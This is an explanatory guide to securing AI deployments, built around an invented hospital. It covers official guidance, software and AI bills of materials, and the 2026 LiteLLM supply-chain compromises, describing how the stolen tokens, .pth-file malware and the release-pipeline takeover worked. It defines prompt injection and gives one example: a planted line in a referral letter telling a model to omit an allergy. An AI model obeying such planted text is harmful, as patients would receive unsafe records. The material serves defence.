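# Secure-by-design AI deployment: managing dependencies, isolating sensitive workloads and keeping software and models patched

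## What an AI deployment consists of and what "secure by design" asks of it

An AI deployment consists of an AI model, the software that loads it, the machines it runs on, the data it reads and the applications people use to reach it. Most organisations that deploy AI make very little of this themselves. They assemble it from dependencies, which are components made by others that the system needs to run. An attacker can tamper with any of these components, and any of them can leak data or turn out to have a flaw.

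"Secure by design" means that a software maker builds and configures its product so that the maker, rather than the customer, does most of the work of keeping it secure. Customers have traditionally done most of this work by changing risky default settings, watching for news of flaws and installing fixes. Government cyber security agencies have urged software companies to adopt the idea since 2023 and soon extended it to AI, where it suits some parts of a deployment much better than others.

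### A hospital with two models

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI model to save its doctors time on discharge letters, the summaries that patients and their family doctors receive when a patient leaves the ward. The model would have to read patient records, which are among the most sensitive data the hospital holds, so the hospital decides to run it on its own servers in the building. It picks an open-weight model, one whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) anyone can download and run. For everyday office work, the hospital buys its staff access to a hosted model, which a provider runs on its own machines and staff use over the internet.

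The hospital is invented, but neither half of the arrangement is unusual. Sotiropoulos works through two similar scenarios in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned. In one, a hospital builds a chatbot for health advice and appointments on an outside provider's model. In the other, a law firm combines an open-access model with its confidential casework. The discharge-letter system has the same set-up as the law firm's, but uses confidential information about patients instead of clients.

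### One request, from the ward and back

A doctor opens a patient's record and presses a button to draft the letter. The records application, which the hospital bought from a software vendor, builds the prompt by combining the patient's notes, test results and medicines with a system prompt. The hospital wrote the system prompt, a set of standing instructions telling the model to use plain English, list every medicine and invent nothing.

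The application sends the prompt over the hospital's network to a gateway, which is software that routes requests from applications to several models and often stores the access keys. The gateway checks that the request comes from the records application, logs it, and forwards it to the model in the building. LiteLLM is a well-known open-source gateway, and several cloud companies sell their own. An intruder who breaks into the gateway could read every prompt that passes through it and, if it holds the keys, use every model they unlock.

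The next component is the inference server, the program that loads a model and uses it to answer requests. Common ones are vLLM, an open-source project that began at the University of California, Berkeley, and Triton, from the chipmaker Nvidia. The inference server splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and usually groups the request with others that arrived at about the same time so the hardware can process them together. It depends on a lot of other people's code, including an operating system, a machine-learning framework such as PyTorch, and many smaller packages.

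The model is a set of files, often many gigabytes in size, made up almost entirely of weights. To run it, the inference server copies the weights into the memory of an accelerator, a chip that performs very large numbers of multiplications at once. This is usually a graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia or AMD. The accelerator combines the tokens so far with the weights, layer by layer, to compute a probability for every possible next token. The inference server picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the letter is complete. Meanwhile, the accelerator's memory holds intermediate results computed from the patient's record, which is one reason a flaw in the chip's software matters to a hospital.

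The finished text travels back through the gateway to the application. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

The parts in the table differ in who can repair them. The maker of each part is normally the one who can write a fix, and the last two columns show who then has to apply it.

| Part | Usual maker | Discharge letters (downloaded model) | Office work (hosted model) |
|---|---|---|---|
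| Application | Software vendor, or the hospital | Hospital or vendor | Hospital or vendor |
| Gateway | Open-source project or vendor | Hospital | Hospital |
| Inference server and its packages | Open-source projects, chip companies | Hospital | Provider |
| Model | The AI company that trained it | Hospital, by replacing, retraining or fencing in the model | Provider |
| Accelerator, with its driver and firmware | Chip company | Hospital | Provider, or the cloud company it rents from |

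In every row except the model's, a fix is usually a new version of a program from people who can read its code and find the mistake, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

Four more terms come up constantly in the official guidance:

- A **hash** is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes, so the hospital can compare the hash of the weights it downloaded with the one the developer published.
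- A **prompt injection** is text placed in material a model reads, which the model then treats as an instruction, such as a line in a scanned referral letter telling the model to leave out an allergy.
- A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse.
- A **guardrail** is a filter, classifier or rule around a model that blocks unwanted inputs or outputs, for example a check that stops any draft containing a second patient's number.

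Official glossaries do not always distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. Sotiropoulos defines prompt injection as the use of prompts to produce unintended or harmful outputs, which would also cover most jailbreaks. The narrower meaning is more useful to the hospital because it separates a jailbreak, which comes from the user, from an injection that an honest doctor triggers without knowing it is there.

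### The principles as the agencies published them

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and nine partner agencies from seven countries published the founding text of secure by design, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, on 13 April 2023. It covers all kinds of software. Three principles came out of this work, and *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partners, restates them for AI.

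The first principle is that makers should take ownership of security outcomes for their customers. An inference server that accepts requests from anyone on the network until an administrator sets a password does not meet this principle, even if the manual carefully explains the setting. The second principle is "radical transparency and accountability", which in practice includes publishing full details of flaws so that customers can act on them. The last is that a company's leaders should organise it so that secure by design is a top business priority, since engineers cannot put security ahead of a launch date if those leaders will not.

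All of this is voluntary, and the original leaders of the US campaign, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, resigned from CISA in April 2025. The agency's acting director, Bridget Bean, said its approach would "evolve" while its commitment to the principles held, Cybersecurity Dive reported. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) described the agency in September 2026 as still trying to move the burden from defenders to software makers. Two months later, Zabierek and Lord started their own organisation to continue the work, according to *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The pair had helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign a pledge to build safer products, which is better evidence of companies' willingness to sign than of safer products.

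### From principles to a European standard

The NCSC and CISA published the AI guidelines in November 2023, together with agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines place responsibility for an AI component's risks on its provider, because users, including companies that build the component into something else, usually lack the visibility or expertise to judge those risks. Under the guidelines, the provider should build in the controls it can and make the most secure option the default. Where a risk remains, it should tell users plainly what they are accepting and how to use the component safely.

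The hospital is both a user of the model and a provider to its own doctors. Under the guidelines, a body is a provider if it has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name, which describes the hospital's role in the discharge-letter system fairly well. It therefore owes its doctors safe defaults and a clear account of what the system gets wrong, the same things it would like from the company that trained the model.

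The guidelines cover every stage of a system's life, from design to maintenance. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and partners from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK expanded the later stages into a guide for deployers, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which gives much more specific instructions. It tells deployers to inspect an imported model in a separate secure zone before bringing it into the main network, and then to run it inside a hardened container or virtual machine. Firewalls should admit only approved connections. The organisation should follow chip companies' notices, install their patches, and be able to return quickly to the last good version of the model. The guide also advises deployers to prefer systems that are secure by design because AI systems are software systems, though that premise fits the inference server better than the weights.

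NSA and its partners wrote the guide for organisations that run externally developed AI on their own premises or in a private cloud. It excludes organisations that only use AI deployed by others, so it covers the AI used for the discharge letters but not the staff's hosted model.

On 1 May 2026, CISA and most of the agencies behind the 2024 guide announced separate advice on AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text (CISA, 2026). ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and its co-authors advise organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks, including secure by design, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A model that only drafts letters for a doctor is not an agent in this sense. It becomes one if the hospital later lets it send the letters and book the follow-up appointments, and work on patient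 records is hard to describe as non-sensitive.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025, turning the 2023 guidelines into something an organisation can check itself against. The code has 13 principles, ranging from staff training to the disposal of old models, and under each one it separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It also assigns duties to roles, including Developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and System Operators, who deploy one within their own infrastructure. In the consultation before publication, 80% of respondents endorsed the government's plan, though this figure measures only how welcome the code was.

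DSIT always intended the code as a draft for an international standard. The European standards body ETSI (2025) issued it as a technical specification in April 2025, with the same 13 principles broken down into 72 items that an organisation can track. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) was adopted as a full European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's version, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025. The Estonian entry does not link the standard to any directive or regulation, which suggests that following it is, for now, voluntary or a matter of contract.

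The British government promised to revise its code to mirror the ETSI standard, which was based on it. In January 2026, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), from the British technology trade association techUK, described the revision as coming soon, but in May the code's official page, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still listed no update. The government's cyber security team has since moved to a new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). A hospital starting today would do better to work from the ETSI standard. The two texts are nearly identical, but ETSI's definition of a System Operator adds responsibility for a system's "ongoing maintenance", which will be much of the hospital's work.

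None of these documents reports a trial showing that organisations that followed the advice suffered fewer breaches. They record what experienced agencies agree on, which is very useful to a hospital deciding where to begin but much less useful for estimating how much a particular measure will reduce its risk.

### Downloading a model and buying a hosted one

Secure by design assumes that a system's maker can be held to its obligations, which is doubtful for a downloaded model. NSA and its partners advise deployers to require a threat model, an account of likely attacks, from the system's primary developer, but a hospital that downloaded a free model from a public website has no contract that lets it require one. ETSI concedes that some of its provisions for Developers are "less applicable" where open-source models are involved, and the operator has to do the work that the developer does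 not. If the hospital chooses a poorly documented model, it has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls to compensate, and share that documentation with its doctors. If it trains the model further on its own past letters, it also takes on a Developer's duties, because it is adapting the model.

In return, the hospital controls which version of the weights runs and for how long, so no supplier can suddenly change the model. It also chooses the guardrails, sees every log and knows which machine holds the records. But it must apply every patch to the gateway, the inference server and the accelerator's driver itself, including at night and on weekends.

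With the hosted model, most of that work passes to the provider, which is much closer to what secure by design intends. The hospital cannot see whether the provider does the work well, but it does control the choice of provider, the contract, the accounts and access keys, and the text it sends to the provider. NCSC and its partners advise checking the provider's own security before signing and putting controls on what staff can send, such as making them log in and confirm before they submit anything potentially sensitive. They also want providers to offer previews and versioned access so that customers can test a changed model before they depend on it. Another duty, from ETSI, matters a great deal to a hospital because it requires an outside developer to tell the operator where and how it will use and store people's data, including any use for retraining.

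The hospital is still in scope when it buys the service, because DSIT lists organisations that use only third-party AI components as likely System Operators, who have duties under that role. The two halves of the hospital's deployment also share a gateway. One wrong routing rule there would send a patient's record to the hosted model, and the provider could not undo that disclosure with a patch.

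## Listing every component: software, models and data

The hospital can patch or replace a component only if it knows the component is there, but its staff didn't choose most of what the discharge-letter system runs. They chose a gateway and an inference server. The makers of those programs chose the packages inside them, which in turn rely on packages chosen by other developers. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An AIBOM also covers models, datasets and other AI components. Neither protects anything by itself, but when a flaw is reported, a good list lets the hospital check whether it uses the affected component without having to ask each supplier.

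### Source, build and finished file

A tool can generate an SBOM before, during or after a program's build. Before the build, it can read the manifest, a file where programmers name the packages they want, and the lock file, which records the exact version of every package the installer chose, including transitive dependencies (the dependencies of dependencies). During the build, it can record what the build system actually fetches and puts together. After the build, it can examine the finished program or container image (a bundle of a program and everything it needs to run) for traces of known components.

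Each method misses some components. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026), an analysis of how SBOM generators work, found that they rely heavily on manifests and lock files. Only one tool, cdxgen, scanned a project's own source code for dependencies, and only when the user changed the default settings, so the tools can easily miss code that a programmer copied in by hand. According to *RelicBOM* (2026), tools such as Syft use product-specific rules to find components in compiled programs, and they miss any component that has no rule. Inference servers contain a lot of compiled code for the accelerator, so the hospital should expect gaps there.

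Tools that read the same files also produce different lists. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of three popular generators with fresh lock files for 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. On the JavaScript projects, cdxgen listed 98.72% of the dependencies, Syft 43.78% and Trivy 32.71%. On the Rust projects, Syft listed all the dependencies and Trivy 83.85%.

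Most of the JavaScript gap arises because Syft and Trivy try to leave out development dependencies, the packages programmers use to build and test a program but not to run it. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program used and none of the 4,930 development ones. That list is reasonable for someone who only runs the program but poor for someone who also builds it, because attackers have used development packages to break in. Both tools still list some development packages, Syft for certain package managers and Trivy because of a bug.

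When a project used a package under an alias, cdxgen and Trivy reported the alias but Syft reported the real name, so a search for one name would miss SBOMs that list the other. When Prado and colleagues removed the lock files, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, which a hurried reader could take to mean there was nothing to worry about.

The study did not test Python, the main language of most AI software, but its review of earlier research describes similar problems in Python. The hospital would do well to require lock files, also scan the finished container image, and use the same version of one tool each time so that a change in the list reflects a change in the software.

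### The minimum elements of 2026

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) is the current official list of what an SBOM should contain. The agency published it with 17 partner agencies on 29 July. It has 17 data fields and replaces a US list from 2021.

Eight fields describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, the algorithm that produced the hash, and its dependency relationships. The other nine describe the SBOM itself: its author, the author's signature, its version and timestamp, the name and version of its format, the name and version of the tool used to make it, and the "generation context", which is whether the author made it before, during or after the build. Because these methods differ so much, a reader can infer a lot from the generation context about what the list probably lacks.

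The agencies also say that an SBOM should cover every component, including transitive dependencies, and that each new release should have a new SBOM. If information is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. The coverage rule is demanding because the agencies want recipients to be able to rule out a flaw when the component containing it is not listed. Recipients could not have done this safely with several of the SBOMs that Prado and colleagues generated.

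The three common tools they tested also fell well short of filling in every field. None named a supplier for any component (the new elements replace "supplier" with the narrower "producer"), and only cdxgen recorded hashes, for about 98% of components. If a hospital asks for a complete SBOM, the vendor will therefore have to do some of the work by hand.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include a software bill of materials (SBOM) in their technical documentation, with full compliance due in December 2027. The SBOM minimum elements, by contrast, create no legal duties.

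### What the G7 added for AI

CISA and its partners apply the same 17 fields to AI software but add none for models or data. For those, they refer readers to *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026. The group consists of the G7 countries' cyber security agencies, working with the European Commission. The French agency, ANSSI, credits its Italian and German counterparts with negotiating the text in its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The G7 text builds on an outline in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

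The G7 list has 50 elements in seven clusters, which come on top of the ordinary SBOM fields.

| Cluster | Elements | What it records | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The AIBOM's author, tool, date and signature | Made by the IT security team after the build |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole system, its parts and how data moves between them | Notes pass from the records application through the gateway to the model |
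| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, licence, training and limits | The downloaded model and its known weaknesses |
| Datasets | 10 | The source, content, sensitivity and licence of the data | Past discharge letters, containing patient records |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of hardware | Inference server, driver and accelerators |
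| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, security policy and links to known flaws | The check that blocks a second patient's number |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures | Uptime and response time |

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) doubt that the G7 agencies' list works as a minimum. The agencies call its elements "not mandatory", so no buyer can treat them as required, and an entry such as "security controls" could be one sentence or fifty pages long. Friedman and Leiserson propose starting with a smaller set of facts that producers can already record consistently. For a model, these include its name, version, hash, licence, supplier, original maker and lineage (the model or models it came from).

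The G7 list mentions a parent model only as an example of what the "model description" might include, next to intended uses and known limits. If someone finds that a popular model is unsafe, the hospital will want to search for everything derived from it, which is much easier if the parent model is recorded in a separate field rather than in a paragraph of description.

### A model in CycloneDX and in SPDX

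The G7 agencies did not specify a file format. The two widely used formats are CycloneDX, from the security community OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation.

*A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that CycloneDX gained its AI fields in June 2023. CycloneDX lists a model alongside the software packages as a component of type "machine-learning-model", and a dataset as a component of type "data". A model's entry can include hashes and links, like any other component's, and a nested "modelCard" section holds details such as how the developer trained the model and what its limits are.

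SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, divides its fields into profiles, each covering one subject, and added one for AI models and one for datasets. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, who helped to write the two new profiles, count 20 fields in the AI profile, five of them required, and 18 in the dataset profile, six of them required (*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, 2025). The fields include training information, limitations, a safety risk assessment and energy use. Relationships between entries connect a model to its data and software. The group postponed fields for configuration and deployment until version 3.1, which makes 3.0 less useful to a hospital that mainly wants to record how it runs a model.

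Rajbahadur and colleagues report that organisations often prefer SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and automating security checks. CycloneDX therefore suits this purpose slightly better, though the hospital should accept either format from a vendor, as CISA advises.

Either format can describe a dataset and a model without proving that the model was trained on that dataset. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) propose a separate signed record for each dataset, piece of code, configuration, set of weights and running system. Every record contains a hash and links back to the records it came from. An auditor can recompute the hashes to see whether anything has changed, or follow the links from a flawed training library to every model that depended on it. They rate their own design above CycloneDX, SPDX and model cards on four tasks,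 but do not report how it performed in a working organisation. They also warn that "trusted" does not mean secure. A dataset that someone poisoned before signing it would still have a valid signature.

### The hospital's entry

Suppose the hospital has trained its downloaded model further on past letters, a step known as fine-tuning. It did this with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the inference server combines with the original ones. A simplified entry might look like this, with invented names and values:

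```
Model:             discharge-letters 3.1
Producer:          Hospital data team, 3 November 2026
Parent model:      Example-8B, release 2, from Example AI
Parent hash:       SHA-256 7c1e...a904
Parent's data:     Withheld by producer
Adapter:           letters-adapter 3.1
Adapter hash:      SHA-256 e05b...41d7
Fine-tuning data:  letters-2021-2025, patient records
Data hash:         SHA-256 19fa...c362
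Inference server:  vLLM, separate SBOM linked
Server image hash: SHA-256 b3d8...77f0
Used by:           Records application, through live gateway
```

The parent and the adapter need separate hashes because replacing either one changes the model's output. The dataset has its own name and hash so that the hospital can find every adapter it trained on the old letters if it discovers that some of them listed the wrong medicines. "Withheld by producer" records that Example AI knows what it trained the model on but won't disclose it, which is more useful than a blank. Linking to the inference server's SBOM means the hospital doesn't have to copy out all of the server's packages.

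### Using the list in an emergency

Suppose attackers hide code in release 4.2.1 of the hospital's gateway software to steal access keys, much as happened to LiteLLM. The hospital needs to know which systems run that release and which keys it must change. Its inventory shows three programs that use the gateway software.

| Program | When it ran release 4.2.1 | Keys it could read |
|---|---|---|
| Live gateway | Never (still on 4.2.0) | Patient-records key, office key for the hosted model |
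| Test gateway | 10 to 12 November, then updated | Test key for the hosted model, log-storage key |
| Research team's server | Since 11 November, inside another package | Office key for the hosted model |

A search for the name and version finds only one system currently running the bad release, the research team's server. The gateway was installed there as a dependency of other software, so an SBOM that listed only the packages the researchers had chosen would have missed it.

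To decide which keys to change, the hospital must search its past inventories as well as the current one. The test gateway no longer runs the bad release, but it did for two days, and the attackers may have copied its keys in that time. The hospital should change the test key, the log-storage key and the office key. The office key has to change even though the live gateway never ran the bad release, because the research server held a copy of that key. The patient-records key can stay as it is, which spares the wards an interruption.

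Neither the 17 fields of the minimum elements nor the G7's 50 include one for access keys, so the hospital has to add that column itself. The column should record only the keys' names and where the hospital stores them, because an intruder who found the list could use any keys it contained.

The hospital can search for models in the same way. If researchers report that release 2 of Example-8B is unsafe, the hospital searches for the parent hash. This also finds any other adapter that a department has built on the same weights under a different name.

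### How complete real AIBOMs are

An emergency search can find only what the entries record, and the entries for downloaded models are incomplete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, from the public site where developers share most open-weight models. An OWASP tool generated an AIBOM for each model and scored its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.31, and the highest was only 68.7.

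Even that average overstates how well the files describe the models, because 20 of the 100 points are for structural fields, such as the format's name and version, which were present in every file and contain no information about the model. The tool awards up to 30 points for model-card information, which is the developer's account of how the model works and where it fails. The average model earned about six of those points.

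| Information | Share of AIBOMs that included it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |

Almost every AIBOM had text in the description field, but only 211 of those descriptions were more than placeholder text. A buyer who checked only that the field was not empty would have passed nearly all of them. Some of the missing information may be the tool's fault. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, probably more because of limits on what it can extract than because of what developers wrote. The study could also check only whether information was present, not whether it was true.

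Smaller studies of automatic generation had similar results. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe a trial at a large software company in which data from websites and outside services could fill 40% of the fields for third-party models. *AIGen* (2026), a tool that combines a developer's own training records with text from a language model, was accurate on structured fields in eight projects but weaker on written descriptions. Software can collect names, versions and hashes fairly well, but someone who knows the model has to explain its limits.

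### Whether suppliers will fill them in

Critics of AIBOMs can argue from those figures that suppliers have little reason to do better. Documentation takes time and earns little. One engineer at a start-up told Rajbahadur and colleagues that the company usually gave documentation the lowest priority and suffered for it later. The largest AI companies have a stronger reason to withhold details, because many treat their training data as a trade secret.

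Friedman and Leiserson accept that those companies will often omit the origin of their data. They would keep the field anyway and have suppliers mark the gap as a "known unknown", so that the buyer at least sees it. They also want buyers to create demand through contracts, and give two precedents. The payment card industry requires companies that handle card data to keep an inventory of their custom software and its third-party components, and US law requires government contractors to certify that they use no hardware from three named Chinese companies. A hospital could similarly require a vendor to know what is in its product and answer questions about it, without first settling what a perfect AIBOM looks like. The weakness, as Friedman and Leiserson admit, is that the buyer has to trust the vendor's word about records it never sees.

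This reply works well for anything the hospital pays for but poorly for a free download, which has no contract. In that case, the hospital's leverage is its choice of model. In the study by Erfan and colleagues, 49% of the models listed with both a research paper and their datasets also had technical limitations listed, compared with 7% of those listed with neither. Since better-documented models exist, the hospital can make documentation a condition of choosing one.

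### Whether hosted models stay opaque

The hospital cannot hash the office assistant's weights, because it never has them, and it cannot list the provider's packages either. CISA and its partners concede that the SBOM model fits cloud services badly, because providers change their software so often that sending a new SBOM each time could overwhelm both provider and customer. The agencies suggest that customers might fetch snapshots automatically instead.

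The hospital can still record its own side of the arrangement. The G7 elements include the outside services a system calls, the data sent to them and whether the provider uses that data to improve its models. The hospital's entry for the office assistant could list the provider, the exact model name and version in each request, the applications that use it, the names of the keys, and the terms on storage and retraining, and mark the hash as withheld. The hospital could then answer its questions about stolen keys and find everyone affected when the provider retires a version. The objection still holds for changes to the weights, because the entry would not reveal whether the provider had made them without changing the model's name.

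### Keeping the list current

An SBOM can be out of date within hours if an administrator installs a package by hand to fix a problem, or a data scientist swaps in a new adapter, which some inference servers can load without restarting. These changes are not new releases, so generating a new SBOM for every release does not record them when they happen. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that an AIBOM cannot fully capture a system's state at a given moment, particularly for AI agents that pick up new tools as they work.

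The usual solution is to generate the list from the running system. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) describe a version they built for secure facilities where researchers analyse health records. Their software lists the installed packages before a job starts, tracks which packages and models the job loads, and records the model's state before, during and after the run. They tested it with a cancer-prediction model in a simulated facility and report that it cut manual oversight by 63%. That is encouraging, but their test jobs finish, whereas the hospital's inference server may run for months, giving people many more chances to change it.

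A simpler routine would cover most of what the hospital needs:

1. The build system generates an SBOM from each finished container image and files it under the image's hash.
2. Every night, a script collects from each server the images it is running, the packages installed in them, and the hashes of the weights and adapters in use.
3. The script compares the results with the filed SBOMs, and a member of staff looks into any difference.
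4. The hospital keeps each night's results with their date, so that it can later find out what ran on 11 November.
5. For hosted models, the script reads the gateway's log to see which model names the applications actually requested.

The comparison should include individual files as well as packages. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) describes a method that checks every file in a deployed system against the system's SBOM and flags those whose origin the SBOM does not explain. Such a file is often harmless, such as a log or settings file, but it could be a model that someone copied onto the server without telling anyone.

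The script should run from a separate machine where possible. Even then, an intruder who fully controls a server can make that server return a false list, so a clean result is weaker evidence if the hospital has reason to suspect the server.

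## Admitting software packages without admitting malware

An inventory records what is already on the hospital's servers. Keeping malware off them is harder, because most of their software comes in packages that strangers wrote and nobody at the hospital has read.

Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. When an administrator uses pip, the standard installer, to install a package, pip downloads the newest version that fits the request. It then does the same for any missing dependencies, and for their dependencies in turn. A request for one package can therefore install dozens, any of which could have changed since the day before.

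Malicious code in a package can run before any program imports the package. Some packages arrive as source code, and pip runs the package's own build script to install them. Others arrive ready-built in an archive called a wheel, which pip mostly just unpacks, so the code inside normally doesn't run until a program imports the package. But a wheel can also put a file ending in .pth into the folder where Python keeps its packages. Python reads these files every time it starts and executes any line in them that begins with "import". Every program that uses that copy of Python then runs the attacker's code first, even if it doesn't use the package. pip is itself a Python program, so using it to uninstall the package also runs the malware.

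Attackers used this trick in both 2026 attacks on LiteLLM. Gateways make good targets because they hold the most valuable keys in an AI system, as Cornelißen points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026).

### March: a token stolen through a security scanner

Trivy, one of the SBOM generators that Prado and colleagues tested, is also a popular security scanner from Aqua Security. In February 2026 attackers stole credentials from the system that builds it. Aqua revoked the credentials it knew about but missed at least one. On 19 March the attackers, a group called TeamPCP, published a malicious version of the scanner. They also repointed 76 of the 77 version labels on the ready-made step that other projects use to run Trivy during a build (The Hacker News, 2026). Projects that requested one of those versions got the attackers' code instead.

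The added code searched the build machine for credentials and then ran the normal scan, so the job finished as usual, according to CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026). LiteLLM was one of the projects that ran Trivy on its own code, and JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* shows that its build script always installed the latest version of Trivy. The build system kept the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI in an environment variable, where the scanner and other programs in the job could read it.

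On 24 March the attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code. CloudSEK calls this chain of events a reconstruction because nobody has published records showing which job leaked which token, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the uploads to a token exposed through Trivy.

The malware in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program imported the infected part of the package, whereas version 1.82.8 added a .pth file, so installing it was enough (Willison, 2026). Both versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and the keys engineers use to log in to servers, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. The .pth file also had a bug. It started a second copy of Python, which read the same file and started a third, and so on until the machine crashed. The crash led someone at the company FutureSearch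 to discover the attack, on a computer where LiteLLM had come with a code editor plugin.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI counts 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is easier to believe because people normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, which is at most about 2,000 times a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would allow only about 80,000 downloads, even if every one had fetched a bad version. From the same numbers, PyPI estimates that 40–50% of all installations took whatever version was newest.

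LiteLLM's official container image escaped, because its makers had fixed the exact version of each dependency.

### What the August count of 2,500 organisations refers to

In August 2026 the security company CloudSEK published a list of more than 2,500 organisations that the attackers may have exposed. That number refers to the March campaign, though people have since applied it to LiteLLM in general. It can't include the October attack, which happened two months after the list was published.

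CloudSEK obtained roughly 434,000 files that it believes the attackers captured, many from build systems, and worked out whose system each came from, so its figure is not a count of LiteLLM's users either. The company told The Hacker News that the result shows potential exposure, and it has not shown that anyone used any given organisation's credentials. Kurmi (2026), in *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations*, analysed the same data and reached the lower figures in the title, but called the organisations victims, which is a stronger claim than CloudSEK makes. Kurmi's company sells protection for build systems, but its breakdown is still useful to anyone running AI because 157 of those organisations had exposed keys for OpenAI's models.

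The Hacker News reports that CERT-EU, the EU's incident response team, concluded with high confidence that attackers got into a European Commission cloud account through the Trivy compromise and took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

### October: a malicious release from the real pipeline

After March, LiteLLM moved its releases into a separate repository, began signing its container images and adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts a release from a named build workflow instead of from anyone who holds the right token. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), all of these defences were in place when the next attack came.

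That attack began with a mistake on 27 May. Someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository, and the file contained an administrator's key to an internal system for running AI coding agents. Staff spotted it, deleted the file about three hours later and noted that the key needed revoking. Nobody revoked it, and anyone could still find the file in the repository's history until 22 October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, sets out what followed:

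1. On 10 October an attacker used the key to take over the agent system. The system held a token for GitHub, the site where LiteLLM keeps its code, so that its agents could propose changes. The token should have allowed little else, but it belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all of an owner's powers.
2. With the owner's token, the attacker collected the tokens of two more engineers.
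3. LiteLLM's release workflow could build only from the company's own account, BerriAI. The attacker wrote a change that let it build from any account. GitHub refused the change because nobody had reviewed it, so the attacker used the owner's token to override the rule.
4. The attacker pointed the workflow at a doctored copy of LiteLLM in an account called Berri-AI.
5. A release needed a second person's approval, normally from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule a few days earlier to get releases out faster, so the attacker requested the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

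The pipeline then built version 1.107.0, signed it and published it at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00 and had the PyPI release frozen by 13:23, an hour and 43 minutes after it appeared. The container images stayed up until as late as 14:20, because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The article refers to tens of thousands of users, but Park warns that downloads include copies fetched by mirrors and build systems, so the number of infected machines is unknown. The rate was about 480 downloads a minute, compared with 780 in March. It may be lower because more users had fixed which version they install, but the two counts come from different organisations and times of day.

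This malware was more capable than March's. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found three added files, two of which Python loads every time it starts. One led to a program that stole credentials, including the AI provider keys in the gateway's own database. The other opened a back door that repeated the theft every hour and fetched new instructions from the attacker. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud keys could reach. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

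### Fewer packages and exact versions

The cheapest control is to install fewer packages. When the hospital removes a package, it no longer relies on that package's dependencies or on maintainers whose accounts an attacker could steal. This would have helped the owner of the computer that crashed in March, who probably never chose to install LiteLLM. It can't protect a gateway that the hospital needs.

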